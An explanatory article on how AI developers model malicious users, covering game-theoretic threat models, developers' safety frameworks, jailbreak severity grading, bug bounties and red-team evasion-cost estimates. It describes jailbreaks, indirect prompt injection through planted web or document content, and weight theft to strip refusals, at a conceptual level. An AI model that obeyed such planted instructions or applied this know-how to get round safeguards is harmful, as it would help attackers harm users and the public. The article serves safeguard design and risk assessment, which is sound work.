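# How AI developers model malicious users: game theory, adversarial risk analysis and worst-case methods

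## What a threat model of malicious users contains

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and can do, and what damage they would cause if they succeeded. Threat models are standard in computer security, and developers of AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants apply them to their own users because a few will want help with fraud, a network intrusion or a weapon. An attacker, or malicious user, is someone who deliberately seeks harmful help from an AI system. A safeguard is any measure that stops or deters attackers, such as training the model to refuse or closing an attacker's account.

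The developer has to choose safeguards before knowing who will attack. Loose safeguards let harmful requests through, while strict ones block legitimate requests. A filter that blocks most questions about pathogens, for example, will also block medical students and vaccine researchers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind recommend careful cost-benefit analysis wherever safety measures would limit the benefits of advanced AI. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and tighten the controls afterwards. They think this approach is inadequate for severe harms, meaning harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, because waiting to learn from the first incident would be too dangerous.

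Developers have to model people they have not met. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) treat the likelihood of malicious use as a function of the model and of the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might misuse it, and they admit that these facts about people are hard to find out. The estimates still matter, because some AI providers have cited the risk of malicious use as a reason to keep tighter control over access to their models.

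### The parts of the model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker by his goals, knowledge and capabilities. Papers on particular defences, such as *ARGUS* (2025), use the same headings. For users of a public AI service, it helps to add the attacker's resources and beliefs, and the harm the developer wants to prevent.

The attacker's immediate goal is to get around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this misuse enablement. An input that achieves it is a jailbreak. Few people want a jailbreak for its own sake, and Rios Insua and colleagues list further aims that range from making money, through damaging a reputation, to killing people. The further aim determines how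 much trouble the attacker will take and what he might do instead. A fraudster who finds an AI service too much trouble can go back to writing his own emails. FAR.AI, an organisation that tests safeguards, raises a related worry in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will readily help them.

Resources are what the attacker has available, such as time, money, skill and accounts. Capabilities are the parts of the system he can act on. A user with a large budget and a user with none may both be limited to typing requests, though the first can send many more. A threat model should also separate knowledge from beliefs. Knowledge covers facts about the system, such as which model it runs on. Beliefs are the attacker's estimates of whether an attempt will work and whether anyone will catch him, and they can be wrong.

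A threat model has to define the harm narrowly enough for someone to act on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) starts from a broad category, such as offensive hacking, and narrows it to a specific pathway, such as writing a computer virus. Experts can then write harmful requests that represent the pathway, and testers can try those requests against the safeguards. The paper's hypothetical developer also sets a threshold, T, and has to argue that the expected harm stays below it. The paper leaves the unit open. It could be deaths per year or financial damage, but without a unit the developer can't weigh the harm against the burden on honest users.

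### Users, outsiders and thieves

The Google DeepMind researchers define misuse as harm that a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause, against the developer's intent. Whether a request is misuse therefore depends on what the user intends. A toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same sentence, but only the poisoner misuses the system. To tell them apart, the developer has only that sentence and whatever she knows about the account.

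The attacker may also be an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, an image or a document, so that an AI system working for somebody else reads and acts on them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *ARGUS* studies an attacker who wants the system to depart from its user's instructions, for example by opening a risky link, and who mainly controls the material that the system reads. The user is then the victim, so checking the user's identity or banning the user's account would not affect the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attacker by their capabilities. A malicious user has query access, meaning that he can submit requests and read the replies, while the outsider controls resources that the system will read.

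A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, doesn't need an account. He can run the model on his own machines, where the developer's filters and bans don't apply, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats protecting the weights as a separate task because many safeguards on a public service depend on the weights being secure.

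### The usual layers of safeguards

Developers layer several safeguards. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer trains the model to refuse requests that might aid large-scale harm. A classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, screens each request, and another screens the request and the answer together. The developer suspends users who make repeated suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and in egregious cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for the same person to open a new account. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and the classifiers on what they find. The Google DeepMind researchers add the option of reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted users.

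All of these defenses sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, describes all current risk-management techniques as flawed, but holds that layering them can give much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether the layers fail on different requests, because two classifiers that miss the same requests protect little better than one.

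*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the goal of making access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for people who should not have it. Refusals and classifiers mainly make access difficult. The risk of a ban or a report to the police can also make it unappealing, but only to someone who expects to get caught, so the threat model should include the attacker's beliefs as well as his skills.

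### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to attackers who know the defences. Hardly anyone outside the developer's staff knows this much, but testers assume it to see how a system holds up against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attacker can send requests and read replies, and knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and might know the architecture but not the weights, or the model but not its training data.

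Someone who uses a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is reached over the internet, is near the black-box end. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), which presents a filter for harmful prompts, assumes such a user. He types in ordinary language and sees whether the system finally allowed or blocked the reply, but he has no access to the classifier's weights or its database of past attacks.

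A black-box attacker can still know something about the system. The one in *ARGUS* has read the public documentation and knows whatever a regular user knows. Some services return the probabilities the model assigned to its words as well as the text, and some let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Vassilev and colleagues classify fine-tuning as a form of control over the model, so a customer can have considerable power over a system he knows very little about.

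Rios Insua and colleagues match each kind of access to a kind of game. In the white-box game, the defender moves first and the attacker acts after observing her choice. In the black-box game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the grey-box game, the defender also moves first, but she has some information that the attacker lacks. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this the most common situation in security. A hosted AI service seems to fit the grey-box game better than the black-box game, despite its black-box label. The attacker arrives after the safeguards are in place and can probe them before committing to an attack, but he cannot look inside them.

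### Terms from game theory

Researchers use ideas from decision theory and game theory to turn a description of an attacker into a prediction of what he will do. An example with invented numbers introduces most of the vocabulary. A developer chooses between a light filter and a strict one, and an attacker chooses whether to attack or stay away. An attack gets past the light filter half the time and past the strict filter one time in twenty.

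Utility is a number that expresses how much a person wants an outcome. Say that a successful attack is worth −20 to the developer, and that the strict filter costs her 2 whatever happens, because of the honest users it turns away. Her expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of Rios Insua and colleagues, with a sum in place of their integral, it is

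$$\psi_D(d,a)=\sum_{\theta} u_D(d,\theta)\,p_D(\theta\mid d,a)$$

where $d$ is her choice, $a$ is his, $\theta$ is the outcome (here, success or failure), $u_D$ is her utility and $p_D$ her probability for each outcome. Against an attack, the light filter gives her −10, which is half of −20. The strict filter gives her −3: a twentieth of −20, less the 2 for honest users.

The attacker has his own utility $u_A$ and probabilities $p_A$. If success is worth 60 to him and the effort of an attempt subtracts 2, his expected utility is 28 for attacking the light filter, 1 for attacking the strict one and 0 for staying away.

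A best response is the choice that gives one side the highest expected utility, given what the other side does; for the attacker, $a^*(d)=\arg\max_a \psi_A(d,a)$. This attacker's best response to either filter is to attack. An attacker who values success at only 12 would attack the light filter, where he expects to gain 4, but not the strict one, where he expects to lose 1.4.

In a Nash equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone. With the committed attacker, "strict filter, attack" is an equilibrium, because the developer would drop from −3 to −10 by loosening the filter and the attacker would drop from 1 to 0 by leaving. With the less committed attacker, if both sides choose at once, an equilibrium exists only if both randomise. Otherwise, the attacker would leave if the filter were strict, the developer would then loosen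 it, and the attacker would return.

Suppose the developer's prior probability, the one she assigns before seeing the relevant evidence, is $p$ that the committed attacker exists and $1-p$ that nobody will attack. The light filter has an expected value of $-10p$ for her and the strict one $-2-p$, so she should keep the light filter as long as $p$ is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

In a zero-sum game, such as a hand of poker between two players, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The filter example is not zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing when the strict filter turns away a medical student, and his wasted effort doesn't benefit the developer. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best choice is also the worst one for the developer, so predicting his choice and preparing for the worst one lead to the same defense. In other games, the two approaches can lead to different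 defenses.

### Predicting the attacker or preparing for the worst

Researchers disagree about which of the two a developer should do. Standard game theory predicts, and to do so it assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues find this doubtful in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. The economist John Harsanyi relaxed the assumption by giving each player a private type. An attacker's type is a combination of goals, resources and beliefs that he knows and the developer doesn't. But both players must still share the same prior over types, which is open to the same objection. Rios Insua and colleagues favour adversarial risk analysis, which requires only the developer's own probabilities about what the attacker wants and believes. She doesn't have to assume that he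 agrees with her about anything, but she does need a source for those probabilities.

The rival approach doesn't use forecasts. Under minimax, the developer picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the filter example, the worst expected utility is −10 for the light filter and −3 for the strict one, so she picks the strict filter whatever the chance of an attack. If that chance is 1 per cent, her expected utility is −2.01 instead of the −0.1 she would get with the light filter, and nearly all of the difference falls on honest users. But if she trusts a forecast of 1 per cent and the true chance is 50 per cent, she keeps the light filter and her expected utility is −5 instead of the −2.5 she would get with the strict one.

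Minimax also requires a threat model, because the developer has to decide which attackers count as possible. If these include an attacker with unlimited time, money and skill, that attacker may get past every safeguard that leaves the service usable, and the minimax choice is then to refuse service to everyone.

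## How developers describe attackers' goals, resources and beliefs

Developers describe attackers mainly in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. Each framework contains capability thresholds, many of which a model crosses when it could help someone with a certain level of skill do a certain kind of damage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish such frameworks. The frameworks describe the attacker's training or funding in some detail but include very little about his beliefs.

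### Attackers in the safety frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates non-novel chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. For non-novel weapons, the attacker is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help such people obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, the attacker is a well-resourced team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Today the team would have to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and a model crosses the threshold if it could take the specialist's place.

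The team can also spend more on getting past safeguards. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers of models at the novel-weapons threshold be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone. For its own models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for non-novel weapons to a wider range of uses. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the standard behind the non-novel weapons protections mainly concerns attackers who have "relatively modest resources and expertise". The plan does not establish how well such protections would work against the team.

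OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides biological and chemical risks similarly. At the High threshold, a model gives meaningful help to a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. At the Critical threshold, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI associates the High threshold with terrorism by non-state actors and the Critical threshold with millions of deaths. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

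Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes one class of attacker for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "low to medium resourced actors". Its two thresholds differ by the harm an attack would cause, with the lower one for significant harm and the higher one for severe harm.

| Attacker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training or modest resources | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Known chemical and biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
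| Expert or well-resourced team | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Novel biological and chemical threats | No separate threshold |
| State-backed users | AI that automates research in key fields | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| No attacker specified | – | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what the model can do to a target, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found new vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These tests show how capable the model is, but not who could get it to carry out an attack or what else that person would need. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, cyber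 risk includes both lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the impact of their attacks. A safeguard that stops beginners from becoming attackers may do little to stop people who were already capable from using the model to do more damage.

Developers' frameworks give limited attention to states as attackers. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Its July 2026 policy instead describes a well-resourced team, and mentions users backed by top-tier states only in connection with AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Google expects that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it doesn't consider the costs of higher security justified, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage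 from a theft.

Developers also exclude some attackers from consideration. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, the rules for protecting model weights at its third AI Safety Level. Google considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by its own staff. By contrast, Anthropic's recommendations for AI that automates research cover malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive.

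Google and OpenAI also consider the other models an attacker could use. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in such a case, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both policies assume that an attacker knows about the less protected model and would switch to it.

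### The attacker in Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an attacker who has basic scientific training and wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic expects the project to take weeks or months and require dozens of queries, because a non-expert would need guidance throughout. A jailbreak would not help this attacker much if it worked for only one question or made the model's answers vague and unreliable. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks that leave the answers detailed and accurate.

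The argument depends heavily on how long the attacker's project takes. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in five to ten, because it will find and fix them quickly. An attacker who needs steady help for two months would therefore keep losing access, but one who could get a complete plan in an afternoon would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic acknowledges that this might be possible and has no confident view of how likely it is. It provisionally left such attackers out of its main analysis because it thinks someone with weeks to spend would benefit more from continuing advice. It also believes the safeguards reduce the risk from short interactions, though it is less sure by how much.

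The report covers seven ways an attacker could get the model's help. He could use a publicly known jailbreak, find one himself, or buy one. He could abuse the access of a trusted customer whom Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. He could steal the model's weights, or use a copy that another thief has released. He could also ask apparently harmless questions whose answers are dangerous when combined. Anthropic considers the public jailbreak the most likely route and the others unlikely.

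Its reasons depend partly on the attacker's capability. An attacker would benefit from his own jailbreak only if he found it well before the many testers and hobbyists who are also looking. It is reasonable to doubt that a lone amateur could do this, but the team in the 2026 policy could hire people to look for one, so developers would need to judge the seven routes again for that team.

Anthropic developed this account with outside experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It keeps the details of its threat models internal. It says there are no solid real-world statistics for quantifying the risk, so the account relies largely on expert judgement.

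### Grading jailbreaks by what they give an attacker

In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, along with an account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. A security professional and a criminal may make the same request, so the scale grades a jailbreak by what an attacker would gain from it. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. The total score on four criteria determines the level.

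The first criterion, capability gain, is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with tools such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that significantly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker has to know which answers to trust. If the score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

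Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. A broad jailbreak lets an attacker repeat the attack on many targets, and is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack.

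Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a jailbreak into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models, which Anthropic separates from hacking skill. Someone can be an experienced hacker but bad at prompting a model, or the reverse.

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester has kept confidential, gets zero.

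Anthropic's staff can raise the resulting level, for instance when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others, but they can't lower it. Because the scores are added, a powerful jailbreak still earns points for capability gain even if only a trusted tester knows about it. This is a cautious choice, since someone else may find the jailbreak later.

In the ASL-3 report, the danger comes from an amateur who becomes able to do something he couldn't do before, but on the cyber scale, a jailbreak that only helps novices scores lower on capability gain than one that speeds up experts. The scale has no criterion for what the attacker wants, how much money he has or whether he expects to be caught. It grades what a jailbreak makes possible, so a developer who wanted to estimate the resulting harm would also need to know how many people would use it.

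### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry propose three stages for assessing how likely a particular misuse is. Researchers first establish whether people can use an AI system for it (plausibility), then how well the system works for that purpose (performance), and finally whether people use it that way in practice (observed use).

At the plausibility stage, which can take place before release, testers try to make the system do the harmful task, or something close to it, once. A success is informative, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or lacked the right tools. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin by counting a misuse as plausible if further training could plausibly make the system capable of it. OpenAI likewise treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It tests versions that hardly ever refuse,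 to approximate the most that attackers could get out of the model.

A system that can do something harmful may be no use to an attacker who has other ways of doing it. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise hadn't tested whether the chatbot was better than an ordinary search engine. Later studies that did make such comparisons had less clear results. The performance stage therefore covers cost, reliability and ease of use, as well as improvement over existing tools.

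Some experiments come close to real conditions. In one that Goldstein and Sastry cite, Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by people and by a language model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that a propagandist could use a model to fake public opinion. The experiment doesn't show whether any propagandist would, and researchers could test that by experiment only if they gave the model to real propagandists, which would be unethical.

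Observed use can correct researchers' assumptions about attackers. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what a model is used for, who uses it and how often. For example, researchers might expect terrorists to ask a model about chemistry, but find that they use it to plan the logistics of an attack. The people asking about chemistry might turn out to work for a state with little expertise of its own. Frequency matters because one question from one terrorist would mean something very different from regular questions from dozens of groups.

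Such corrections matter because analysts tend to assume that adversaries will act as the analysts themselves would, an error called mirroring. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

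Companies that host their own models can look for misuse in users' requests. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. OpenAI investigates misuse of its products and disrupts influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that malicious actors already use AI to scale up attacks, make them more sophisticated and lower the barriers to entry. This establishes that cyber attackers are interested in AI, but it is too general for a developer to learn how many of them are novices or how much the AI helped.

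The attackers whom developers observe also may not be the kind their risk thresholds describe. Developers would learn little about how a would-be bioterrorist behaves from detecting a hundred propagandists. OpenAI limits its framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It handles persuasion, including influence operations, outside the framework because the risks don't meet its criteria. It also notes that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, for which past misuse is a limited guide.

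### Detected attackers and paid testers

Developers can only count the attackers they detect. Suppose that 900 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a service, and that its monitoring detects half of the careless ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. The developer's records will show 450 careless attackers and 5 careful ones. Careful attackers make up 10 per cent of the total but only about 1 per cent of her records. In general, the share of type $k$ among detected attackers is

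$$\frac{n_k q_k}{\sum_j n_j q_j}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of attackers of that type and $q_k$ is the probability of detecting one. The developer can count the attackers she has detected, but without an estimate of $q_k$ she can't work back to $n_k$.

Google considers evidence of past misuse attempts when it chooses safeguards, requiring stronger ones if attempts are frequent and allowing weaker ones if they are few. But a service with poor monitoring will also record few attempts, so before weakening its safeguards, a developer would have to know that its monitoring would have detected any attackers.

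Paid testers can help because the developer knows that they are attacking. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks, and plans to check how well its monitoring identifies participants who get past its defences. This would give an estimate of $q_k$, but probably one that is too high for careful criminals, because the testers have permission to attack and don't suffer if the monitoring flags them, so they have less reason to hide.

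Testers and criminals also have different goals. At the time of its 2025 report, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and breadth. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed about 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. That may attract someone who sells jailbreaks, unless the black market pays more. Anthropic watches for signs that it does. Someone who needs the jailbreak to build a weapon has no reason to hand it in at these prices.

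In an earlier public challenge, the testers' motives probably affected the results. Anthropic asked testers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons and graded each answer for detail. On seven of the questions, the average successful jailbreak scored lower than a model without safeguards. On one of them, the jailbreaks averaged 5.1 and the unprotected model 8.6, with a passing mark of 5. Anthropic took the gap as evidence that many jailbreaks make a model less capable, but acknowledged that much of it probably arose because testers moved on as soon as they had passed. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have had a reason to keep asking for more detail.

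### What attackers believe

Developers have at least some evidence about what attackers want and can do. They have published much less about what attackers expect to happen to them. In the filter example from the previous section, the committed attacker expects to gain 1 by attacking the strict filter. Now suppose that being caught would cost him 20, and that he puts the chance of it at $q_A$. His expected gain becomes

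$$1-20q_A$$

Suppose an attacker attacks if he believes the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent and stays away if he believes it is higher. His decision depends on what he believes the chance is, even if he is wrong. Two attackers with the same aims and resources can therefore behave differently if only one of them thinks the developer is watching.

The frameworks mostly avoid describing attackers' beliefs by relying on safeguards that work whatever the attacker believes. OpenAI lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users: that they can't get harmful help, that monitoring will stop or catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. A developer could establish the first two without knowing whether any attacker expected to be caught. The third depends on users' intentions, which fear of being caught might influence, but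 OpenAI doesn't estimate that fear.

Anthropic considers a black-market purchase unlikely, partly because the buyer would run an additional risk of detection. This would deter only a buyer who knew about the risk and took it seriously, and Anthropic offers no evidence on whether buyers do. Bounty programmes can't provide that evidence because their participants aren't afraid of arrest. Records of detected attackers are also a poor source because they leave out people who stayed away because they expected to be caught.

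## Estimating how much effort misuse takes and who will pay it

To decide whether her safeguards are good enough to release a model, a developer needs a description of the attacker, a measure of how well the safeguards work, and a threshold they have to meet. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats the choice of measure and threshold as a key challenge. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, propose measuring how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. They then estimate how many attackers would spend that much time and how much harm those attackers would do.

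They model the attacker as a novice, meaning someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### The evasion-cost curve

The developer first hires a red team to try to get useful answers to the experts' harmful requests despite her safeguards. The requests cover each stage of the attack she wants to prevent. She hides the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, because they might tune the safeguards to the test. She then grades each answer the red team gets from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a version of the model without safeguards).

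For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards, which gives a safeguard evasion-cost curve. The curve's shape shows what kind of weakness the tester has found. A tester who gets two answers in the first 40 hours and 30 in the next five hours has probably found a universal jailbreak, while one who needs 20 hours for every answer has to start again each time. The developer separately estimates the time that account bans would add and includes it, then combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the end of the test.

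Clymer and colleagues give the testers several advantages over a novice. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, who can take the requests in any order, use other AI models, and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The contractors earn a bonus for doing well, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them should own shares in the developer's company, because they would then profit if the model passed.

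When grading testers' answers, the developer must choose between realism and caution. A real attacker often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and he loses time when he acts on a wrong one. The developer could imitate this by penalising testers for wrong submissions, but testers who had seen the requests before would already know the answers. In the main version of the method, testers don't see the correct answers in advance, but they can submit up to once every five minutes without penalty. This makes their task easier than the attacker's, so the developer will tend to overestimate the risk.

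The curve is hardest to draw when the safeguards are strong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that red teams spent thousands of hours in total on that model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's stated aim was to make universal jailbreaks take a great deal of effort to produce, and the testing suggests that they do. But if nobody succeeds, the developer learns only that a jailbreak takes more effort than the testers spent, and has little to extrapolate from. Clymer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for one safeguard, the patching of newly found jailbreaks. Whenever a tester finds a rare jailbreak, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different tester, which produces more data on how quickly patching works.

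### From time to risk

The next step is to work out how the lost time changes an attacker's chance of success. For this, the developer needs three time-cost curves, each giving the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time $t$. The curve $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ applies if she doesn't release the assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ if she releases it without safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ if she releases it with them. Experts also estimate the number of attempts per year, $a$, the expected damage from each success, $D$, and the distribution of the time attackers will invest, with density $f(t)$. Clymer and colleagues call this distribution attackers' willingness to pay. The yearly risk in each case is

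$$R_i=aD\int_0^\infty p_i(t)\,f(t)\,dt,\qquad i\in\{\text{none},\text{pre},\text{post}\}$$

and the uplift, the risk that the protected assistant adds, is

$$U=R_{\text{post}}-R_{\text{none}}$$

Experts can estimate the first two curves, but the developer has to derive $p_{\text{post}}$ from the red team's results. Let $Q$ be the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when nothing stops him, and $E(r)$ the total time he needs to evade safeguards for $r$ requests. Then

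$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose the novice makes three requests a day. Without safeguards, 84 requests take him four weeks. If evading the safeguards for those 84 requests takes another four weeks, he is as likely to succeed after eight weeks with safeguards as after four weeks without them.

Experts estimate the two curves from weak evidence. In the most direct experiments, called human uplift trials, one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can ethically carry out the resulting attack plans, so researchers must judge success by proxies. The results of expert red-teaming depend on who takes part and what resources they get, according to *Toward a Threat Actor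 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A curve drawn from tests on biology PhDs would be a poor guide to novices. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also finds that red-team reports rarely compare the model with ordinary tools such as web search, so they provide little evidence about $p_{\text{none}}$.

### A worked example

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. The table gives invented figures for attackers who work for 4, 12 or 26 weeks. The safeguards double the time needed, so the protected column shows what attackers would achieve with the unprotected assistant in 2, 6 and 13 weeks.

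| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 26 weeks | 20% | 3% | 10% | 5.4% |
| **Expected damage per year** | | **100** | **400** | **188** |

Without AI, each attempt has an average 1 per cent chance of success, so the expected damage from 10 attempts is 100. The unprotected assistant raises the average chance to 4 per cent and the expected damage to 400. With safeguards, the average chance is 1.88 per cent and the expected damage is 188. The safeguards therefore reduce the expected damage added by the assistant from 300 to 88.

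The most persistent attackers, who spend 26 weeks, make up a fifth of the total but account for 48 of the remaining 88, because they can lose half their time to the safeguards and still have three months left.

This calculation depends on how the delay varies between attackers, as well as on its average. Suppose that the safeguards don't delay half of the attackers at all, while the other half take three times as long. On average, attackers still need twice the time. But among those who invest 12 weeks, half now have a 5 per cent chance of success and half have a 1 per cent chance, the same as after four weeks of work without safeguards. Their average is 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when everyone faces the same delay. $E(r)$ is therefore a random variable in the model, and the developer needs the spread of the red team's results to estimate it.

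In at least one version of the paper, the formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ mistakenly contains the curve $p_{\text{pre}}$, although the definitions require $p_{\text{none}}$. In this example, the misprint would make the uplift 188 − 400, or −212, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant makes the world safer.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues make six assumptions. They accept that some are false, but believe a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

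The example assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time. But a useful assistant might encourage more people to try. If it raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the damage would be 282 with the protected assistant and still 100 without AI, so the assistant would add 182. A developer who used 15 attempts in both cases to be cautious would raise the baseline to 150 and estimate the added risk at only 132. A conservative estimate would need a separate number of attempts for each case.

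They also assume that attempts are independent. In practice, attackers may all use the same published jailbreak, which makes many attempts easier at once. This doesn't change the expected damage if the developer has the right success probability for each attempt, because expected values add whether or not attempts are independent. But it makes very bad years more likely, and a single discovery can make her estimate of $E(r)$ wrong for every attacker.

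Two of the assumptions exclude fast attackers, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 report also left out of its main analysis. The paper assumes that every novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, and that he wants a fixed number of requests answered each day and gains little from extra ones. The developer in the paper patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, so a novice who can use only three answers a day gets about three from a new jailbreak before she patches it. The paper leaves faster threats to future work and acknowledges that the whole approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm.

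A further assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The formulas use the same $D$ whether or not the attacker has the assistant, so they leave out any extra damage it could help him do, such as by choosing a more damaging target or spreading a computer virus further.

Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, which gives an odd result when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards made everything take ten times as long, an attacker with 12 weeks would make about a week's worth of progress, and the formula would put his chance of success below 0.4 per cent. But he has a 1 per cent chance without any AI, so a sensible attacker would give up on the assistant and use something else.

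### Other models an attacker could use

The paper's baseline is a world without this particular assistant, but attackers in that world may still use another AI model. If the developer measures $p_{\text{none}}$ by giving a control group only a search engine, she will attribute harm to her assistant that attackers could have done with a competitor's.

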